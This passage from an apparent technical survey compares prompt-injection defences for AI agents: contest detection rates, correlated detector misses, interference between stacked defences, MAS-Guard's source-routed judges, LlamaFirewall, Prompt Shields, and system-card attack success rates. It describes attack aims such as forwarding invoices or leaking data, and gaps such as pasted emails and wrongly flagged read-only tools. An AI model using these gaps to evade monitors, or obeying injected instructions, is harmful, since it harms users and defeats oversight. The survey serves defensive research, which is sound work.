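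The organisers measured the share of teams that eventually succeeded among those that tried. These are the results for the hardest retrieval task, which required the assistant to find a figure in another email and send it out, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% |
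| All four | 16.6% |

Multiplying the four separate rates gives 4.4%, much lower than the actual 16.6%, but this is not a fair test of whether the defences fail independently. A skilled team is likely to beat several defences, and teams chose which versions to attempt. Every version also had some defence, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o-mini would have resisted without one.

The detectors differed more in how many attempts it took to beat them. Across all retrieval settings, successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions before they beat the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These counts varied a lot between teams.

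Evading a detector also seemed to make an attack weaker. In the first phase, the assistant called the email tool for about 19% of the submissions that a detector had flagged, but only 4% of those that went undetected. Some undetected submissions were not serious attacks, which must explain part of the difference. If evasion explains the rest, a filter also weakens the attacks that get past it, a benefit the combination formulas leave out because they treat the attack as fixed.

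### Which attacks the contest's detectors missed together

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call the tool. The text classifier caught 60.4% and the judge caught 99.4%. TaskTracker caught 76.1% using activations from Phi-3 and 88.1% using activations from the newer Phi-4. For pairs of detectors, the table compares the number of attacks both missed with the number expected if their misses were independent.

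| Pair | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 39.6%, 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Classifier, TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 39.6%, 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3), TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 23.9%, 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Classifier, LLM judge | 39.6%, 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Every pair of detectors missed more attacks jointly than it would have if their misses were independent. The two versions of TaskTracker, which use the same method, had the most strongly correlated misses ($\rho \approx 0.32$). The correlation between the classifier and TaskTracker was only 0.07 with Phi-3 and 0.18 with Phi-4. This supports combining detectors that work in different ways. However, the contest may have added some correlation, because participants wrote some of these emails to get past all the defences at once.

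The judge was so accurate that the other detectors could add little. All the detectors together caught 99.8% of attacks, compared with 99.4% for the judge alone. The classifier caught only about a third of the attacks that the judge missed, well below its usual 60.4%. Attacks that were hard for the judge tended to be hard for the classifier too.

The organisers also measured false alarms on 1,000 real business emails from the Enron collection. The classifier flagged none of them, the judge 5.0%, and the two TaskTrackers 4.0% and 5.7%. In total, 10.0% of the emails were flagged by at least one detector, which the organisers consider too high for real use. The total would have been 14.0% if the false alarms had been independent, but it was lower because the detectors tended to flag the same emails.

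This 10.0% should not be paired with the 99.8% detection rate, because the two tests used different thresholds. The false-alarm test used the contest's original thresholds, while the rerun that produced the detection rate used 0.99 for the classifier and TaskTracker, a value chosen to avoid false alarms on a set of short synthetic emails.

For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions to the system prompt, and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. After that, no submission succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences active. Because these changes came together, it is unclear which one helped most. The attacks had also become harder for the text classifier to detect, and its first version caught only 42.5% of those in the second phase.

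### Defences that interfere with each other

The combination formulas assume that adding one check leaves the other unchanged. That is reasonable if the filter only passes or drops text, but many defences rewrite it, so the next check works from an altered version. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DefenseComposer* by testing 13 defences on AgentDojo, alone and in combinations of up to four, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

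Without a defence, 13.3% of attacks succeeded. Pairs of text defences reduced this to 7.1% on average, and pairs that combined a text defence with a limit on tools or a check on tool calls reduced it to 1.7%. The mixed pairs completed 16.0% fewer harmless tasks than the better of their two defences alone, a slightly smaller loss than the 19.8% for pairs of text defences. This is the most direct evidence that combining a text defence with an action defence is better than adding a second text defence. But it covers only two action defences: ToolFilter, which restricts the tools available to the agent, and Task Shield, which checks each proposed call.

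A simple pair of defences, markers around outside text and ToolFilter, gave the best results. With both in place, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 80.0% without defences. It also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

No attack succeeded against a stack of four defences, but the agent completed only 2 of its 40 harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. Only six matched a failure that one of the defences caused on its own.

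In one such case, the user asked the agent to post an exact message to the Slack channel with the most members. A defence that paraphrases text reworded the request, and both the agent and the action check, Task Shield, worked from the new wording, so the agent posted the wrong message. In another case, a defence added a marker to a file's ID number, and the file tool reported that no such file existed.

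Passing the right information between defences fixed some of these failures. When the software recorded where each piece of cleaned text came from, the four-defence stack completed 35.0% of harmless tasks, up from 5.0%, and its ASR stayed at zero. An action check in particular needs the user's original words and the tool outputs that justify a call. Task Shield blocked one correct Slack message because it had not received the channels' membership lists.

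A filter with many false alarms can ruin a combination by itself. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the filter PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to zero. But the undefended model already resisted more than 90% of those attacks, and the filter reduced the model's utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adding an action check that blocks independently could not recover any of that loss. A cascade might, since the second check could overrule the filter's false alarms.

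All these rates get worse when attackers adapt to the defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to three complete stacks, the ASR rose from at most 0.4% to between 8% and 11%. The simple pair and the four-defence stack both had an ASR of 8%, so the larger stack gave no extra protection against these attacks despite its low utility.

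### Tests with both direct and indirect injections

A developer who wants to protect both chat input and incoming email would need detection rates for each layer on each type of attack. No published test of a combined system appears to provide them. The closest is *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), which tested four defences, separately and together, on systems of several cooperating agents. The defences sign messages between agents, clean the text agents pass to each other, limit each agent's privileges, and look for unusual behaviour.

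Across 14 routes of attack, the full set reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow. Injections in tool outputs were the most dangerous category, with a 43% success rate before any defence. Some direct and some indirect attacks still succeeded. Like LlamaFirewall's results, these are success rates, so they do not show how many attacks each layer detected.

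*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a filter that searches for known patterns and found a limit to how well input filtering can detect subtle indirect injections. It recommends adding a check on the output but leaves measuring the combined detection rate to future work.

Meta has published separate detection rates for its two layers. Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of direct jailbreaks, as noted earlier. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attempts to hijack an agent's goal in Meta's private data, at a 2.5% FPR. The formula for blocking when either layer fires only works if both rates are measured on the same attacks, so the 0.4% miss rate it gives here is meaningless.

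## Separate detectors for user messages and retrieved content

The wording of an instruction often doesn't show whether it came from the user or from a stranger's email. But the software around the agent can usually identify the source, because user messages and tool outputs reach it by different routes. It can then use the source to choose which detector to run on the text and what that detector checks for.

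A detector mainly needs to look for attempts to override the developer's rules in user messages, and for any attempt to direct the agent in tool outputs. Separate detectors also allow separate thresholds, which matters because a threshold set on typed prompts can fail badly on documents.

### The three experts in MAS-Guard

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Oracle. Its three detectors, called "experts", are LLM judges that use the same model, Gemma 4 26B, with different prompts.

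| Expert | Runs on | Receives | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt injection | User messages | The latest user message | Is the user trying to override the rules, extract hidden instructions or jailbreak the model? | Block |
| Tool-result injection | Tool outputs | Recent tool outputs and the latest user message | Does the returned text act as an instruction to the agent? | Block |
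| Unintended tool call | Proposed calls, unless all are marked read-only | The conversation, the proposed calls and the tool descriptions | Does the action serve the user's task? | Ask the user |

Suppose again that a user asks for a summary of today's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward an invoice. The first expert reads only the user's request and allows it. The second reads the mail tool's output, with the request as context, and should block that output. If it doesn't, and the agent proposes forwarding the invoice, the third expert checks the call, because forwarding changes something outside the conversation. A summary doesn't require sending mail, so the third expert should ask the user to confirm.

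Other checks can examine the same event, and the strictest verdict wins. If $E$ is the set of checks that apply to an event and $a_k$ is the verdict of check $k$, the decision is

$$a = \max\left(\{\text{allow}\} \cup \{a_k : k \in E\}\right)$$

where the verdicts, from least to most strict, are allow, reflect, confirm and block. "Reflect" sends the agent feedback so that it can correct itself. Only one of the three experts applies to any given event, so they never disagree with each other about the same text. The rule matters when an expert and one of the system-wide checks described below give different verdicts.

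The experts are prompted to allow anything ambiguous. The third expert also checks only whether an action fits the task, not whether its arguments are correct, so like other action verifiers, it can miss a payment to a false account.

Kachuee and colleagues had an AI agent write the prompts by examining each version's errors, proposing a revision and testing it. The aim was to maximise the average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless items passed, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%. The 2,200 examples came from AgentDojo, InjecAgent, τ-bench and two other benchmarks, none of which they used in the final evaluation. They do not report the error rates of the finished experts.

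MAS-Guard adds system-wide checks to applications in which several agents work together. The developer writes a charter for each agent, describing its role, what it may send and receive, and which capabilities it needs. A language model checks whether a message fits the charter, and fixed rules in code check simpler things, such as whether one agent may contact another.

### What each layer stopped

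Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent. The table shows the ASR as they added each layer, along with their results for LlamaFirewall, Meta's combination of Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck.

| Benchmark | Typical aim of the attack | No defence | Three experts | Experts and semantic checks | Full MAS-Guard | LlamaFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
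| ACIArena | Spread instructions between agents | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| AgentLeak | Expose private data | 23.1% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | Make the agent use a malicious tool | 44.6% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 13.2% | 19.6% |
| OmniLeak | Expose database records | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| OverThink | Make the model reason for longer | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
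| TAMAS | Misuse a team of agents | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Overall | | 27.1% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 22.1% |

The overall figures weight each benchmark by its number of attacks, and OverThink supplies 2,324 of the 6,615. OverThink and Agent Security Bench together account for about 92% of the improvement from the three experts. If all six benchmarks counted equally, the attack success rate would fall from 22.3% to 9.2% with the experts, 5.5% with semantic checks added and 5.3% with all components. The experts would still make the largest difference, but the semantic checks would matter more than they do in the overall figures.

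Kachuee and colleagues did not test the three experts separately. The OverThink test comes closest to isolating one. In it, an agent answers factual questions using retrieved documents, and an attacker adds an unrelated puzzle to a document. The attack succeeds if the model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as it does on the clean document, and at least 256 more. Because the user's question is harmless and the agent's charter has no restrictions in this test, the tool-result expert probably accounts for the whole drop in the attack's success rate, from 34.5% to zero.

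That expert seems to have caused few false alarms on clean documents, since the agent answered 80.7% of the questions correctly with MAS-Guard and 81.3% without it. But blocking an attacked document also withholds the facts the user needs. The evaluation measured utility only without attacks, so it does not show how often the agent could still answer after a document was blocked.

Agent Security Bench mixes direct and indirect injections with other attacks, such as false entries in the agent's memory. The experts cut the attack success rate on this benchmark by two-thirds, but the result does not show which expert was responsible. In one example, a user asks for a summary of research on quantum computing, and an attacker has appended an instruction to the same message. The user-message expert blocks the whole message, so the attack fails but the user gets no summary. A simpler defence, marking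 the message as untrusted, also stops the attack and lets the agent complete half of the task.

The experts made almost no difference on ACIArena, where a compromised agent passes instructions to others. None of the three is designed for messages between agents. The semantic checks halved the attack success rate on ACIArena and also helped on AgentLeak and TAMAS. In one TAMAS case, someone claiming to be a director expanded a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The experts allowed the request, but a semantic check blocked it because it exceeded the authority granted in the charter.

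These gains depend on how much the charters reveal about the test. An AI model wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and a separate set of sample cases. ACIArena's charters prohibit the kinds of leak and sabotage that the benchmark tests for, and AgentLeak's list the permitted and forbidden data for every case. A developer who knows an application well could also write detailed rules, but would know less about what attacks to expect.

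The fixed rules had little effect. Alone, they reduced the overall attack success rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Adding them to the other layers reduced it from 5.1% to 4.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the attacks used permitted routes and ordinary message formats. But such rules require few resources and still apply when a harmful message reads like a normal one.

MAS-Guard also reduced the overall ASR with two other agents, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok 4.3, although 26.6% of the ACIArena attacks on Grok still succeeded. Overall utility fell by 1.6 percentage points with GPT-5.6-Terra and by about half a point with the others. The researchers did not simulate users' answers to requests for confirmation, so each request stopped the action. Real users would approve some legitimate actions, and perhaps some harmful ones.

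The evaluation supports the system as a whole better than it supports routing by source, because the researchers did not compare the experts with a single prompt for all text, using the same model and development examples. That comparison was needed to isolate the effect of routing.

### Why LlamaFirewall did worse than in Meta's test

In Meta's own evaluation on AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate by about 90%. Kachuee and colleagues found a reduction of only 18% overall, but 56% on Agent Security Bench.

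Much of the difference comes from the type of attack. The attacks in Agent Security Bench are meant to make the agent call a tool that the user didn't ask for, which is what AlignmentCheck looks for. An OverThink attack only has to make the model think for longer. The model need not take any unrequested action, and the puzzle need not contain the explicit override that Prompt Guard 2 looks for. Most of the gap between the two systems comes from OverThink. Without it, LlamaFirewall's overall ASR would be 14.9%, compared with 12.1% for MAS-Guard's three experts and 23.0% with no defence.

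The settings also differed. Kachuee and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Llama 4 Scout, a model Meta had not used for it. They set Prompt Guard 2 to block at a score of 0.9 and let content through if a scanner failed. Meta's agents were older models with different weaknesses. No experiment separates these causes. The developers of a competing system ran the retest.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tools on the agent, a flaw that may also have inflated the ASR without a defence here. If the 44.6% came from the same code, part of the improvement for both systems may reflect how they handle those forced tools.

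### Prompt Shields

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a service for applications on its cloud platform, has one detector for attacks by the user and another for attacks in documents, which include emails and web pages. *Azure Prompt Shields*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes an interface that accepts the user's prompt and the documents as separate inputs and counts tool outputs as documents.

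The user shield covers four types of attack: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations embedded in a message, role-play meant to remove restrictions, and encoded text. The document shield covers the same four and adds six more:

- falsifying or hiding information
- gaining access to systems
- stealing, changing or deleting data
- making the model unusable
- fraud
- spreading malware

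The longer list makes sense because a document has no authority to give the agent orders. Microsoft's example of a document attack is a request to publish a notice about a security breach on the company's blog. A communications manager might have good reason to type the same request.

Developers can configure the shields separately. For example, they can have the document shield block what it flags while the user shield only logs what it flags. This is useful if one shield raises many more false alarms than the other. Microsoft's documentation gives no detection or false alarm rates for either.

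The document shield can also run with Spotlighting, which is off by default. In this service, Spotlighting marks documents by converting them to Base64. The conversion makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push large ones over the input limit. References to the encoding also sometimes appear in the model's responses, which can confuse users.

### Published results with and without safeguards

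Developers of the models that power agents also publish some test results. They usually report the ASR with all safeguards on and with all safeguards off, so the figures do not show how much a detector for retrieved content contributes. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed results. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave separate results for different uses of the model, unlike other developers' cards.

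The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on how the model is used. According to VentureBeat, the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an attack success rate of zero in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

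Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would pass 78% after eight attempts. It took up to 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes at 200 attempts. That test is closer than a single attempt to what an attacker who can send many emails or invitations could do.

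In a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. This 70% reduction cannot be compared directly with the result for Opus 4.6, because the model, the task and the number of attempts all changed.

More recent models resist more attacks. The Decoder reports that, according to the July system card for Claude Opus 5, no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. On the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan has also run a large public competition in indirect injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and US government AI institutes.

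In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for their successors also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

As models improve, it becomes harder to measure how much detectors add. If the undefended model resists every attack in a test, a detector cannot lower the ASR. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published at the launch of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, credited improvements in both the model and its safeguards but called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

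### When the source label is wrong

Routing text to a detector by source works only if the source label shows who wrote the text, and often it shows only how the text reached the agent. For example, a user may paste a stranger's email into the chat and ask for a reply, or forward a whole thread to an assistant that takes instructions by email. In both cases, the stranger's words arrive as part of a user message.

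In MAS-Guard, the tool-result expert would not run on the pasted email, because no tool returned it. The user-message expert would run, but it detects users trying to break the rules and classifies ordinary task requests as harmless, so an instruction to forward an invoice to accounts payable would probably pass. The tool-call expert could still flag the forwarding, but it evaluates the action against the conversation, where the instruction now appears among the user's own words, which can weaken this check too.

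If the user-message expert did detect the injection, it would block the user's question along with the email, as in the quantum-computing example. Software that kept the question and the email separate could drop only the email and tell the user why.

Microsoft partly addresses this problem by letting developers run the document shield on user messages as well as tool outputs. This can catch an attack in pasted text, but it also checks users' messages against the longer list of suspicious requests, which users are entitled to make. A user who asks the agent to delete old files might trigger an alarm meant for documents. A chat window could instead detect pasted text and send only that to the document shield. This would help with pasted emails, but people also paste instructions they wrote themselves.

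Files that a user uploads are easier to handle because the software can label them as documents, even though they arrive with the user's message. The label should stay with the text if the agent later copies it into a note or passes it to another agent. Otherwise, an attacker's instruction can appear to be the agent's own words. In the ACIArena results, the three experts barely changed the ASR when messages between agents were not checked, which suggests that keeping the label matters a lot.

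Labels can also exempt content that should be checked. To reduce false alarms, Microsoft suggests that developers consider exempting trusted sources from the document shield. Exempting the user's whole calendar would be risky because it also contains invitations from other people. A safer exemption would cover only events that the user created and nobody else can edit. MAS-Guard has a similar weakness in the read-only flags that developers set for each tool. It checks tools that have no flag, but skips any that a developer has wrongly marked as read-only.
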